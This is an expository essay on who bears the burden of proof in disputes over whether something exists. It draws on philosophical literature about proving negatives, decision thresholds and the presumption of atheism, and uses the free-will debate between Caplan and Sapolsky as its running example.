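# Burden of proof in disputes over whether something exists

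## What a burden of proof is and why disputes about existence turn on it

A burden of proof is a requirement to support one's position with evidence or argument. Courts assign it by rule. In a criminal trial, for example, the prosecutor must prove guilt, and the defence does not have to prove innocence. People who disagree outside court about whether something exists have no judge to assign the burden, and they tend to fall back on one of two rules: whoever denies the thing must argue, because anybody can observe it, or whoever asserts it must argue, because nobody has ever observed it.

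Each rule works well in some cases. If someone looks out of the window and says it is raining, a companion who denies it needs a reason, and would sound odd asking for an argument first. But if a laboratory announces that it has achieved cold fusion, a nuclear reaction at about room temperature, it has to produce its data before physicists who have never seen such a reaction need to argue against it. Both examples come from *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, a philosophical paper by Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster on when one side of a dispute has more to prove than the other.

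People apply both rules to free will. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *A Short Essay on the Freedom of the Will*, "I observe that I choose freely, at least sometimes", and adds that readers who introspect (attend to their own mental states) will observe the same. He asks for a single argument for trusting introspection less than sight or hearing. The Stanford biologist Robert Sapolsky puts the burden on believers. In the Harvard Gazette's *You did it of your own free will* (2024), he writes that behind any behaviour is an unbroken chain of earlier causes, with no "causeless cause to be found". Sapolsky (2025) complains in *In defense of our lives as biological machines* that people often challenge sceptics to prove that there is no free will, when believers should "prove where free will fits into this". By "this" he means everything biologists know about the causes of behaviour, from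 the brain chemistry of a millisecond ago to the evolution of a million years ago.

Caplan and Sapolsky cannot both be right about who must prove his case first. Neither can win by repeating his rule, because each rule relies on a premise about observation that the other rejects. Rain and cold fusion are easy cases because everyone involved agrees on who has observed what.

### Having evidence and presenting it

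An existence claim is a claim that at least one thing of a stated kind exists; to deny it is to claim that none exist. A presumption, or default, is a position that stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century writer on rhetoric whom Aijaz and colleagues quote, called it a "pre-occupation of the ground" and distinguished having the presumption from being the more probable view. A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet a burden. It may be the balance of probabilities, proof beyond reasonable doubt, or, at the strict end, a valid argument from self-evident premises. Two people can agree about who bears the burden and still argue because they have different standards in mind.

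"Burden of proof" covers two requirements, which Aijaz and colleagues distinguish. An attitudinal burden is the requirement to have enough evidence for what one believes or acts on. A dialectical burden is the requirement to present one's evidence at a given stage of a discussion. They compare the two to having a visa and showing it. A foreign visitor to the United States needs a visa the whole time but has to show it only at certain moments, such as on arrival.

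Their main example is a person in pain, say a recruit whose drill sergeant insists that nothing hurts. The recruit feels the pain, which is excellent evidence, but cannot show the feeling to the sergeant. The recruit can writhe, which is a sign of having the evidence, or remind the sergeant that a girder fell on the recruit a minute ago, which is separate evidence that the sergeant can weigh without feeling the pain. The reminder may shift the dialectical burden to the sergeant, who would then have to give a reason for still saying that nothing hurts. The attitudinal burden does not shift, because the recruit needs evidence for the belief that it hurts both before and after the exchange, and has it both times.

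The two burdens can also differ in weight. An attitudinal burden gets heavier only as the standard of proof rises, but a dialectical burden also gets heavier as the obligation becomes more pressing or the evidence harder to get. A prosecutor with clear evidence in hand has an easier task than one who alleges a poison that takes twenty years to act, though both must satisfy the jury beyond reasonable doubt.

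Denying a claim also carries an attitudinal burden. On this account, a negative attitude to a claim is a positive attitude to its negation, so a person who believes that there is no free will needs evidence for that belief. Someone who insists that nobody should take a view needs grounds for that too. Whether one side has a heavier burden than the other depends on what the discussion is for and what the parties already know.

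Caplan's evidence for free will resembles the recruit's evidence for pain. If introspection does reveal free choice to him, he has met his attitudinal burden even though he has no evidence he can show Sapolsky, and failing to satisfy Sapolsky would not make him unreasonable. The comparison is imperfect because the sergeant accepts that people feel pain and doubts only this recruit's, while Sapolsky doubts that introspection could reveal free will to anyone. It is also hard to think of an equivalent of the girder, because a choice fixed by earlier causes and one left open by them may look exactly alike from outside.

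### Why one instance is enough, and a denial takes a search

A person can prove that there are black swans by producing one, but proving that there are none requires accounting for every swan there is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* attributes this point to Popper, the philosopher of science, and gives the example that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that nobody could see one somewhere else. The denial of an existence claim is a universal claim. "There are no black swans" amounts to "every swan is some other colour", which a single black swan refutes. So when an existence claim has no limits of place or time, observation can prove it, and thereby refute its denial, but cannot conclusively refute the claim or prove its denial.

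The philosopher Mark Balaguer looks for free will in "torn decisions", where two options seem equally good to the person and nothing beforehand settles which one they choose. In reply, Sapolsky grants that one pure case would prove that free will exists, but he thinks no such case ever occurs in a biological organism. He had set a similar test in his 2023 book *Determined*, asking for a neuron that acts as a "causeless cause". In his review of the book, the philosopher John Martin Fischer objects that this test is too easy in one respect, because a neuron that fired purely at random would pass it without giving the person any control.

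Fischer's objection is a good one, because a single instance proves an existence claim only if the parties agree on what an instance would be and could recognise one. An uncaused choice would be very hard to recognise. Neuroscientists often find brain events that they cannot yet explain, and showing that such an event has no sufficient cause means showing that something does not exist, which again requires a search. People who believe in uncaused choices therefore also have to prove a negative.

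The asymmetry concerns conclusive proof, which few discussions require. Some people infer from it that the asserter must argue, because producing one instance is the easier job, but it leaves open who should argue first when both sides seek something weaker.

### "You cannot prove a negative"

The slogan "you can't prove a negative" exaggerates the difference between proving that something exists and proving that it doesn't. Even Richard Dawkins concedes in *The God Delusion* that nobody can absolutely prove the non-existence of anything. But the philosopher Steven Hales argues in *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005) that the slogan is false. Logicians can prove that no proposition is both true and not true, which is a negative. Anyone who can prove a positive claim can also prove that it is not false. The slogan is also a negative, so a proof of it would refute it.

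The slogan also fails for claims about existence, even if it was only meant for things like unicorns, as a defender might answer. Some descriptions, such as "round square", contradict themselves, so we can know that nothing fits them without searching.

Sudoku provides two less trivial cases. The solver gets some digits of a nine-by-nine grid as clues, and a proper puzzle has exactly one solution. No proper puzzle has only seven clues, because at least two of the nine digits would be missing from the clues, and swapping those two digits throughout any solution would give another solution. This impossibility proof covers every seven-clue puzzle, so nobody has to check them individually.

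Nobody has such an argument for sixteen clues, so McGuire, Tugemann and Civario searched for a puzzle by computer (*There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, 2012). They listed every completed grid, counting rearrangements of the same grid as one, which left about 5.5 billion. They then used a program to search each one for a sixteen-clue puzzle, which took about 800 processor-years spread over a year of real time. They found none, and wrote that "had one existed, we would have found it". The search proves the negative because the number of grids was finite, they checked all of them, and the program could not miss a puzzle that was there. Someone who checks the fridge and reports that there is no milk reasons in the same way, to a lower standard.

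It is harder to show that something is absent from a forest than from a fridge. However many searches for Bigfoot fail, a believer can say that the animal is in the next stand of trees. Hales answers that reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones never gives certainty, whether the conclusion is positive or negative. For example, "all swans are white" looked safe until people found black swans in Australia. He is right about general claims. Still, one captured Bigfoot would settle the matter about as firmly as anything can be settled, while failed searches can make Bigfoot improbable but can't settle the matter that firmly, however many there are.

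How improbable a failed search makes a thing's existence depends on the prior probability and the likelihood ratio. The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before the new evidence. McGuire and colleagues had good reason, before they began, to expect their search for a sixteen-clue Sudoku puzzle to fail. Adding any one of the 65 missing digits to such a puzzle would give a seventeen-clue puzzle with the same solution, so one grid would contain 65 seventeen-clue puzzles. Among the nearly 50,000 known seventeen-clue puzzles, no grid had more than 29. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Seeing no milk in a well-lit fridge is very improbable if there is milk and nearly certain if there is none, so the ratio heavily favours "no milk". Seeing no Bigfoot on a short walk is almost as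 probable if the animal exists as if it does not, so the walk should change hardly anyone's mind.

Likelihoods also depend on auxiliary assumptions, the background beliefs people use to work out what a hypothesis predicts, such as how an instrument works. *A consensus gentium Argument* (2024), a probabilistic analysis of free will, treats them as crucial. Hales's own argument about unicorns relies on one. He assumes that if unicorns had existed, the fossil record would contain evidence of them. Since it contains none, he concludes that they never existed. The reasoning is valid, but the assumption would be doubtful for a rare animal that lived where bones rot.

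### The positions on free will

An existence claim is about a particular kind of thing, but "free will" can refer to several. In *Free Will*, Derk Pereboom distinguishes the ability either to act or to refrain, the ability to act without being determined to do so by causes beyond one's control, the ability to act on reasons, and the control that moral responsibility requires. Almost nobody denies that people can act on reasons. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the control that moral responsibility requires, and more narrowly about whether people ever deserve blame or praise simply for what they did, apart from any good that blaming or praising them might do.

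Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, the state of the world a thousand years ago allowed only one present, including what each person had for breakfast. Physicists have not settled whether it is true, and Pereboom describes both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compatibilists argue that coercion and irresistible urges take away a person's control but mere causation does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) notes that philosophers sometimes state the view as one about moral responsibility instead, because most people think moral responsibility requires free will.

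Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Its defenders argue that in a deterministic world a free agent would need control over the laws of nature or over events before the agent's birth, and that nobody has such control.

In debates about free will, libertarianism is the view that free will exists and requires determinism to be false. Caplan holds this view, and says a being has free will if it can choose more than one thing given all the other causes at work in the universe.

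Hard determinists are incompatibilists who accept determinism and deny free will. According to Pereboom, most present-day sceptics instead think that the disputed sort of free will is very unlikely or impossible, whether or not determinism is true. A sceptic who showed that it is impossible would have proved a negative without having to examine anyone's brain.

Caplan and Sapolsky, then, both use "free will" to mean roughly a choice that earlier causes do not fix. Compatibilists mean something else, and Fischer, a compatibilist, objects that Sapolsky's definition excludes their view. Many compatibilists think a person who weighs reasons and acts on them is exercising free will, so they consider the search for a causeless neuron irrelevant. Whether anyone has observed free will depends on which definition the speaker is using.

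To settle who must argue, the parties first need to establish what kind of thing is in dispute and whether the burden at issue is having evidence or presenting it. They then need to ask whether circumstances place a heavier burden on one side, whether disbelief is the default, and what would count as observing the thing. If people have looked and found nothing, the parties have to work out how strongly that counts against its existence and whether the instruments could have detected it at all. For free will, this means examining introspection first, then brain experiments, and assigning the burden only after considering both.

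## Deciding when one side owes more argument than the other

Whately gave the presumption to the established position, but the parties to a dispute about existence may not agree on which position that is. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, recall a dialogue by the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley in which Hylas believes in matter and Philonous does not. Hylas admits he has no good reason for his belief but intends to keep it until Philonous gives him a good reason to drop it. Philonous answers that the proof "should lie on him who has the affirmative". Each thinks the presumption favors him, Hylas because his belief came first and Philonous because Hylas is the one asserting something. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid sided with common belief, writing that people of ordinary understanding agree on certain principles and regard anyone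 who denies them as a lunatic or as lacking common sense.

Dare and Kingsbury think all three men were wrong to look for a side to favour. They argue that when people only want to find out what is true, neither side should normally bear a greater burden of proof.

### When only the truth is at stake

Courts and formal debates are the usual models for an uneven burden, but Dare and Kingsbury point out that neither aims mainly at truth. Under one New Zealand debating society's guidelines, an adjudicator cannot penalise a team for an error of fact or logic unless the other team points it out. This is a sensible way to test debaters, but it would be an absurd way to find out whether the motion was true. Courts sometimes refuse evidence that they know would help to establish the facts. When New Zealand police found marijuana in the pocket of Chris Fowlie, the president of a group campaigning to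 reform the marijuana laws, the judge ruled the search unreasonable and dismissed the charge. The presumption of innocence also serves people's rights rather than truth. A court treats the accused as innocent without taking a view on whether they are.

Someone who wants only the truth has no such reason to favour a side. A person who gives a claim a probability of 0.7 has to give its denial 0.3, so evidence that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. If this person calls a question settled only at 0.9, the claim and its denial both have to reach 0.9 to be believed, and the person suspends judgment when neither does. Treating the claim as the default would mean still believing it at 0.2, and giving it up only when the denial reached 0.9. Aijaz and colleagues agree with Dare and Kingsbury at least that when truth is the only aim, the attitudinal burden (having enough evidence) is equal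 on both sides.

Dare and Kingsbury's example of a misplaced burden comes from medicine. In the early 1980s doctors accepted that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and they prescribed a bland diet and antacids. In 1983 two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began reporting a link between ulcers and a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. In one study every patient with a duodenal ulcer had the bacterium, and nobody without gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, had it. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected only eight of the 67 submissions for its 1983 meeting, including Marshall's report of this study. Marshall later swallowed the bacterium to give himself gastritis. In 1988 he and Warren ran a double-blind trial comparing antibiotics with the standard treatment. It clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did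 not accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury argue that gastroenterologists had required overwhelming evidence before they would abandon the view "no acid, no ulcer."

Dare and Kingsbury partly concede that the case is less clear than it looks. They quote a critic who points out that acid-suppressing drugs healed about 95 per cent of ulcers within several weeks and were remarkably safe, while the first widely used antibiotic for the bacterium had side effects, some of which closely resembled the symptoms of the disease. Doctors therefore had a reason to ask for more evidence before prescribing antibiotics, whatever scientists ought to have believed about the cause of ulcers. The 1983 study also left scientists some room for doubt, because finding a bacterium in people with ulcers does not show whether it caused the ulcers or arrived after them.

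It is hard to tell from a single refusal whether a committee has set an unfair standard or merely thinks a new theory improbable to begin with. The difference shows over time, because a low prior probability rises gradually as evidence comes in, while a default remains until the evidence is overwhelming. The six years between the trial and the official change of treatment are therefore better evidence for Dare and Kingsbury's diagnosis than the rejection in 1983.

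Many scientists would say that newcomers should have more to prove. Dare and Kingsbury reply that newcomers have the same burden but usually more work left to do, because supporters of the established theory can point to experiments already done. Aijaz and colleagues give the example of an astronomer who relies on the Earth's being a slightly flattened sphere. The astronomer needs evidence for this as much as any doubter needs evidence against it, but does not have to repeat Newton's arguments every time the subject comes up. Dare and Kingsbury would say that the burden here is equal and only looks unequal, while Aijaz and colleagues would say that the burden of having evidence is equal but the burden of presenting it is not. They seem to disagree mostly about what to call a burden.

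### When one mistake costs more than the other

Dare and Kingsbury allow an uneven burden where safety matters more than truth. Suppose a handyman's ladder is too short to reach the gutters, and the owner of the house offers a longer one. The handyman may reasonably want an assurance that the borrowed ladder is safe before climbing it, and he can refuse to climb without anyone proving that it is unsafe.

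A short calculation gives the strength of evidence he needs. Let *p* be the probability that the ladder is safe. Climbing a safe ladder brings a benefit *B*, the clean gutters, and climbing an unsafe one brings a cost *C*, the fall. Staying on the ground brings neither. The expected value of climbing is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is above zero only if

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If a fall is 99 times as bad as clean gutters are good, then *B* = 1 and *C* = 99, and the handyman should climb only if the probability that the ladder is safe exceeds 0.99. Suppose he puts it at 0.95. Climbing is then worth 0.95 − (0.05 × 99), or −4, so he should stay down. He should still think the ladder is very probably safe, because his refusal to climb is not evidence that it is unsafe.

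Aijaz and colleagues, who replace the handyman with a brother, make this point in a footnote. They imagine an insurer that forbids the brother to climb the ladder unless it passes a certain test. If nobody carries out the test, the brother has to stay down, though he may still reasonably believe the ladder is safe. In the main text they write, less precisely, that anyone who takes the ladder to be safe has a burden of proof and anyone who takes it to be unsafe has none. This is right only if "taking it to be unsafe" means keeping off it. A brother who tells the neighbours that the ladder is dangerous has made a claim about it and needs evidence.

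According to Aijaz and colleagues, the attitudinal burden becomes unequal only when one mistake would be worse than the other, so high stakes alone do not make it unequal. They describe a driver, late for an appointment, who reaches an unexpected fork in the road. Let *p* now be the probability that the appointment is to the left, *V* the value of arriving on time and *L* the loss from missing it. Going left is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and going right is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*. Left is better whenever *p* is above one half, however large *V* and *L* are, because a wrong turn is equally bad in either direction.

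A criminal trial is more like the ladder. Dare and Kingsbury cite the saying that it is better for a hundred guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to jail. If a wrongful conviction is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the same formula gives a threshold of 100/101, or about 0.99. Arguments about whether to punish people whose free will is in doubt depend on such a threshold.

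In a dispute over whether something exists, the consequences of a mistake can put the burden of proof on either side. Someone who wants to swim in a tropical river needs strong evidence that there are no crocodiles, because they lose little by staying out. A company deciding whether to dig an expensive mine needs strong evidence that there is gold. Deciding not to swim or dig doesn't show that the river has crocodiles or that the ground has no gold.

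### When one side should present its evidence first

Even people who want only the truth have limited time and cannot look everywhere for evidence. Aijaz and colleagues argue that these limits are enough to give people unequal dialectical burdens, or requirements to present evidence. The heavier burden falls on whoever would help the discussion most by speaking next.

Suppose the driver at the fork finds good evidence that the appointment is to the left. A passenger who thinks it is to the right should now give a reason to reconsider. The passenger's evidence has to meet the same standard as the evidence for going left, but the passenger is the one who has to produce it. Aijaz and colleagues add that a slight edge for the left would not shift the burden in this way. It would help no one if the burden shifted with every scrap of evidence.

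When a claim is already very plausible, the challenger normally has to argue against it. If a stranger says that his name is Chris, asking him to prove it is pointless. The same goes for "dinosaurs are extinct", because people have taken all reasonable steps to check and would probably know by now if it were false. A speaker can even have no dialectical burden to defend a claim while failing to meet the attitudinal burden of having good grounds for believing it. If a normally reliable person reports rain after a careless glance out of the window, a companion who doubts it still has to say why.

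Someone who makes an outrageous or improbable claim has to argue for it. A person who says that the Crimean War was faked can also say that all the documents were faked, so trying to refute the theory is probably a waste of effort, but asking for the evidence behind it may be worthwhile. If the theorist can cite evidence short of proof, such as a government leak or an expert, people who deny the theory may then have as much to explain as the theorist does.

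The burden may also fall on whoever has evidence that others can inspect. Tax authorities ask taxpayers to document their income because taxpayers have the records. Dare and Kingsbury accept this as an exception to their rule, since an uneven burden here helps get at the truth. They also accept an exception that puts the burden on the party with less access to the evidence. A used-car buyer, who knows little about the car, has to find out what is wrong with it because the seller has a motive to keep quiet.

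These rules of thumb depend on who is supposed to be convinced. Aijaz and colleagues retell a story in which a man told the pianist Edward Steuermann that he had written an essay demonstrating why nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did play it from memory, and the man accused him of lying. Onlookers who want to know whether such playing is possible can take Steuermann's word, since he is an authority on his own playing. But if Steuermann and the man are trying to reach agreement, Steuermann has to offer something more. If there is a piano nearby, he could do so in a few minutes by playing a piece they both know.

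The conditions about plausible and outrageous claims cannot settle whether Caplan or Sapolsky should argue first, because the two disagree about whether free will is plausible or outrageous. An audience that already shares one man's background beliefs can still use these conditions to decide whom to question. The condition about inspectable evidence is more promising because the two men don't have to agree beforehand on how plausible free will is. Under this condition, a person with data to show owes more argument than a person whose evidence is an inner experience, although the data still have to be relevant to the question.

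### Whether courtroom burdens belong in conversation

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford made a more radical objection in 2007. They argued that talk of a burden of proof has little point unless there is "a threshold degree of conviction above which an action should be adopted", in a passage quoted by Aijaz and colleagues. A court needs such a threshold because it has to convict or acquit. Two people who discuss free will over dinner need not do anything afterwards. If the conversation moves one of them from a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, it has achieved something, whether or not that crosses a threshold. Most arguments about what exists have no such threshold either.

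Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, report that Hahn and Oaksford call borrowing the burden of proof from law a "hasty transference" and blame Whately for starting it. Walton and Macagno reply that trials and conversations share a structure, and illustrate this with an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M not to. M will invest only if persuaded that the investment is profitable. If M remains in doubt, B gets his way without having said anything. A therefore has a burden that B lacks, the risk of failing to persuade M, even though there is no judge or rule of evidence.

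Walton and Macagno's example doesn't show that anyone bears a burden of proof when no action depends on the answer, which their argument needs it to show. M has to decide whether to part with money, so M has the sort of threshold that Hahn and Oaksford say a burden requires. Walton and Macagno themselves describe the conversation as one about what to do that turns into one about what is true.

Walton and Macagno draw a more useful distinction, between a dispute and a dissent. In a dispute, each party has a thesis and has to prove it. In a dissent, only one party has a thesis, and the other succeeds by raising enough doubt about it. Sapolsky, who holds that there is no free will, is in a dispute with Caplan. A listener who says only that Caplan has not made his case is in a dissent with him, and does not need a theory of the brain. People often slide from doubting a thesis to asserting the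 opposite. The scholar Richard Gaskins, whom Walton and Macagno cite, thinks that people increasingly argue in public that they are right because nobody can prove them wrong. Such speakers have raised doubt about the opposing thesis but have not proved their own.

Walton and Macagno also distinguish a global burden, which is what a party must prove by the end and to what standard, from the local burdens that come and go as each side makes and answers particular points. A global burden needs an agreed issue, and they acknowledge that ordinary conversations often begin without one. They answer that without some issue, nobody could say whether a remark was relevant. That is a good reason for Caplan and Sapolsky to agree on the issue before they start, but it does not show that people who have not done so have any burden.

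### Whether the challenger has to argue or explain

Even when everyone agrees that one side has the burden of proof, it may be unclear why that side has it and what would discharge it. Bodlović (2020) observes in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations* that "whoever asserts must prove" has at least three meanings. It can put the burden on whoever speaks first, whoever says something controversial, or whoever makes a positive claim. Suppose someone opens a conversation by announcing that trees do not exist. The first two readings put the burden on that person, but the third puts it on whoever believes in trees.

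Bodlović then asks what people owe when they reject a presumption. The usual answer is an argument, which he takes to mean reasons that the other party already accepts or is likely to accept. He thinks this is too demanding for presumptions that rest on evidence. In his example, Diane says that the Earth is a globe, and Steve, a member of the Flat Earth Society, says that it is a disc. Steve has rejected nearly everything that Diane would normally appeal to, and she has no idea what might persuade him. If he explains that the government fabricated the evidence, he won't persuade her, but she can respond to it by asking why the government could not equally have invented the flat Earth theory to distract people from a controversial law. So Steve must first give either an argument or an explanation, though he will eventually need an argument if he wants to win.

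Other presumptions rest on the consequences of a mistake. Mark and Alice have an invitation to a party and a train to catch. There is roughly an even chance that John will be there, and they agree that his presence would ruin the evening, so Mark proposes staying at home. If Alice replies that her tea leaves show John isn't coming, she has explained her view, but Mark doesn't believe in tea leaves. They will still stay at home and will have lost some of the little time they had. She would do better to ring John and ask him. Bodlović concludes that the rules of discussion should permit explanations here but strongly recommend arguments.

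A debate about whether free will exists has no deadline, such as a train to catch. It is more like the argument between Diane and Steve, at least in that the parties can take little for granted. Someone who tells Caplan that he does not observe his own free choices has rejected the observation he starts from. By Bodlović's reasoning, that person need not refute Caplan at once, but should at least say what Caplan is observing instead, or why he is mistaken. Caplan would then have a specific claim to answer.

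### How people assign the burden in practice

In *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof* (1996), the psychologists Bailenson and Rips had people read dialogues between two speakers and choose the one with the greater burden of proof. Readers put more of the burden on whoever made the first claim, and sometimes put less on a speaker who ended with a challenge such as "What's your evidence?"

Bailenson and Rips (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof*, ran an experiment to rule out the possibility that the first speakers simply had weaker claims. They wrote nine short disputes, on subjects such as abortion and baseball, in which two speakers took turns to make three claims each. Each dispute had two versions with the same claims, one begun by the supporter of a position and the other by the opponent. Each of 48 people read one version of every dispute and said which speaker had "got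 more to do" to prove himself or herself correct. Bailenson (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof in Interactive Arguments*, describes a preliminary test in which students rated the claims in isolation on a scale from 1 to 7. In six of the nine disputes he replaced some claims to bring the two sides' ratings closer together, and afterwards the average gap was 0.16 points.

The readers gave the first speaker the greater burden in 58 per cent of cases, or about 250 of the 432 judgments. An even split would be 216, so the effect is statistically reliable but modest. It cannot come from what the speakers said, because every claim appeared equally often on the first speaker's side and on the second's.

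Readers also rated opening claims as weaker when they were part of a dispute (2.67 on average) than when the same claims appeared in isolation (3.09). The two papers differ on whether readers' ratings of the claims predicted which side they assigned the burden of proof. Bailenson reports a significant correlation for the later claims in a dispute, while Bailenson and Rips, who compared ratings of the two speakers' claims at each stage, found no significant correlation in two-sided disputes.

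Dare and Kingsbury regard such findings as interesting but irrelevant, because people may assign the burden wrongly. They are right that a rule is not legitimate just because most readers accept it. The question in the experiment was also ambiguous. A reader may think that a speaker has "more to do" because the speaker is further from proving the case, not because the speaker is obliged to argue first.

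Still, the 58 per cent figure is a reason for caution when judging such a dispute. Among theories of the burden of proof, only the rule that whoever starts an argument must support it makes the burden depend on which of two equally good cases comes first, and that rule has nothing to do with what exists. If the effect carries over to longer disputes, readers of an exchange between Caplan and Sapolsky on free will may ask more of whoever opens it.

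## Deciding whether disbelief is the default

Sapolsky wants believers in free will to argue first. Under a stronger rule, which would help him more, whoever says that a thing exists must argue for it, and if the argument fails, everyone should conclude that the thing does not exist. A listener who found Caplan's case unconvincing would then have to deny that anyone has free will, even if Sapolsky had said nothing.

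Philosophers developed the rule mainly in disputes about God. Robin Le Poidevin, quoted in Jonbäck's *Default Agnosticism* (2021), calls it the "almost orthodox view". On this view, atheists need not defend their position until a believer produces a compelling argument, and anyone left in doubt should be an atheist.

The rule makes two claims, one about who must argue and one about what to believe if nobody gives a good argument. A person can accept one without the other, because someone who lacks evidence for a thing can either deny that it exists or withhold judgment. For example, someone who has heard no argument that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even should not conclude that it is odd, and anyone who thinks existence claims are different has to explain why.

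### What Russell's teapot supports

In *Is There a God?* (1952), the philosopher Bertrand Russell complains that many orthodox people speak "as though it were the business of sceptics to disprove received dogmas". He imagines claiming that a china teapot is orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars, and that it is too small for any telescope to reveal. Nobody could prove him wrong, but he would be talking nonsense if he went on to say that nobody should therefore doubt it.

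The teapot example shows that people may doubt what they cannot disprove, but not that they should deny it, because withholding belief in the teapot is already doubting it. Russell is just as careful elsewhere in the article, where he says there is no evidence that the universe has a purpose but declines to assert that it has none.

Russell later went further and made a claim about probability. In a remark that *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, an online collection, takes from the book *Dear Bertrand Russell* (1969), he says that nobody thinks the teapot "sufficiently likely to be taken into account in practice", and that he thinks the Christian God just as unlikely. Anyone who makes this claim about God has to give a reason for thinking God as improbable as the teapot, and the fact that nobody can disprove either is not one.

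Russell also imagines that ancient books affirmed the teapot and schools taught children about it. People would then think anyone who doubted it eccentric and send for a psychiatrist. If Russell is right, Reid was wrong to treat a belief as established because nearly everyone around him held it.

### From poor arguments to denial

In 1966, the philosopher Michael Scriven wrote, "Atheism is obligatory in the absence of any evidence for God's existence." Dare and Kingsbury quote the passage as an example of a misplaced burden. Scriven thought the right attitude to Santa Claus is disbelief rather than suspended belief. Norwood Hanson, a philosopher of science, similarly concluded that God does not exist from the fact that, in his view, believers' reasons are all poor. He held that people use the same method to establish that there are no green goblins and no Loch Ness Monster. If Hanson is right,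 agnostics who find every argument for God poor should disbelieve rather than suspend belief.

But people often give poor reasons for things that are true. A child who says that the Earth is round because footballs are round has not given a reason to think it is flat. Hanson's method seems to work for the Loch Ness Monster because an animal that size, in a lake that people watch constantly, would probably have left better evidence than blurred photographs. It seems to work for Santa Claus because adults know that parents fill the stockings. People have evidence against both, so neither is an example of denying that something exists merely because there is no evidence for it.

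In 1985, the philosopher of religion Thomas Morris proposed a condition for denying an unsupported existence claim. Jonbäck reports that, for Morris, people may deny such a claim only if they are in a good position to judge it, meaning that they would probably have reasons in its favour if there were any. Someone looking into a well-lit fridge is in a good position to judge whether it contains milk, but someone on a short walk is not in a good position to judge whether Bigfoot exists. Morris thought that nobody meets the condition for God, and therefore that atheism deserves no special presumption.

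P. J. McGrath replied that Morris's condition would force people to be agnostic about the Greek and Roman gods, elves and leprechauns, since nobody can guarantee that such beings would leave evidence. Jonbäck points out that Morris requires only that they would be likely to leave evidence. The Greek gods would most likely have left some, so people can deny that they exist. The same reasoning may count against the all-powerful and perfectly good God that Morris had in mind, who would presumably want people to know that he exists.

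Morris's condition still has trouble with an example from the philosopher Robert McLaughlin, who imagined someone claiming, without any grounds, that a three-headed hippogriff (a mythical cross between a horse and a griffin) is alive on the fifth planet of the star Vega. Nobody on Earth would have evidence of this animal if it existed, so the condition requires agnosticism about it. Jonbäck finds this hard to accept and suspects that something is wrong with the condition. Holland (2001), in *Consistency in Presuming Agnosticism*, also defends the presumption of atheism against Morris.

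Morris is right that missing evidence counts against a thing's existence only where one would expect to find evidence. But there can be other grounds for denying that something exists. The hippogriff, for example, may be improbable even before anyone considers who has looked for it.

### Flew's atheist only lacks belief

The best-known defence of the rule is weaker than its name suggests. In *The Presumption of Atheism*, Flew (1972) argues that debate about God should start from atheism, with the burden of proof on the believer. But he presumes only "negative atheism", which means not believing in God. He does not presume "positive atheism", the assertion that there is no God, which is what most people mean by "atheism".

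Flew decided against calling this a presumption of agnosticism because an agnostic, in his view, has already conceded that "God" expresses a coherent idea that some being might fit. His negative atheist has not conceded this, so the believer has to explain what "God" means and defend the idea against the charge of incoherence before giving reasons to think such a being exists. Flew notes that everyone has a fair idea of what the Loch Ness Monster would be before the argument about it starts. Free will is more like God in this respect, because people use the term for several different abilities.

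Flew's model is the presumption of innocence. He notes that evidence can defeat a presumption, but not an assumption. He adds that a presumption can be the right starting point even when evidence defeats it. For example, it was right to presume George Joseph Smith innocent at first, even though a court then proved him guilty of many murders.

Flew argues from the purpose of the inquiry. People who ask whether there is a God want to know the answer, and knowing requires good grounds as well as being right. Until someone produces such grounds, he concludes, the only reasonable positions are negative atheism and agnosticism. He does not rely on the old legal maxim that whoever affirms something must prove it because, he points out, anyone can reword a denial as an affirmation, for example by proposing that "this house takes its stand for positive atheism".

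This argument supports withholding belief but not denial, which also needs grounds. The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig makes this point in Reasonable Faith's *Excursus on Natural Theology (Part 26)* by renaming the denial of God "schmatheism" and asking for arguments for it.

Flew uses "atheism" to mean only a lack of belief in God, but philosophers normally use it for the claim that God does not exist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017). Flew's definition would cover even some people who think that God probably exists but stop short of believing it. Because the word is the same, a reader who agrees to start from atheism in Flew's sense may later feel justified in claiming that God does not exist, without having heard any further argument.

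*A Reply to Flew's "The Presumption of Atheism"* (Evans, 1972) compares Flew's believer to the affirmative side in a debate, which loses if it offers no grounds, even if the other side says nothing. But losing a debate doesn't make the motion false. If the believer and the positive atheist both try to prove their case and fail, the audience is back at Flew's starting point, believing neither. Likewise, if Caplan fails to show that people have free will and Sapolsky fails to show that they don't, Sapolsky does not win by default.

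### Beliefs that do not rest on argument

Scriven's rule applies where there is no evidence, but a belief can have evidence without having an argument. The philosopher John Hick, whom Flew quotes, holds that religious people don't infer God's existence, just as other people don't infer the existence of the world they see around them. He says that if religious people's experience is coherent, persistent and compelling, it is rational for them to believe what they cannot help believing.

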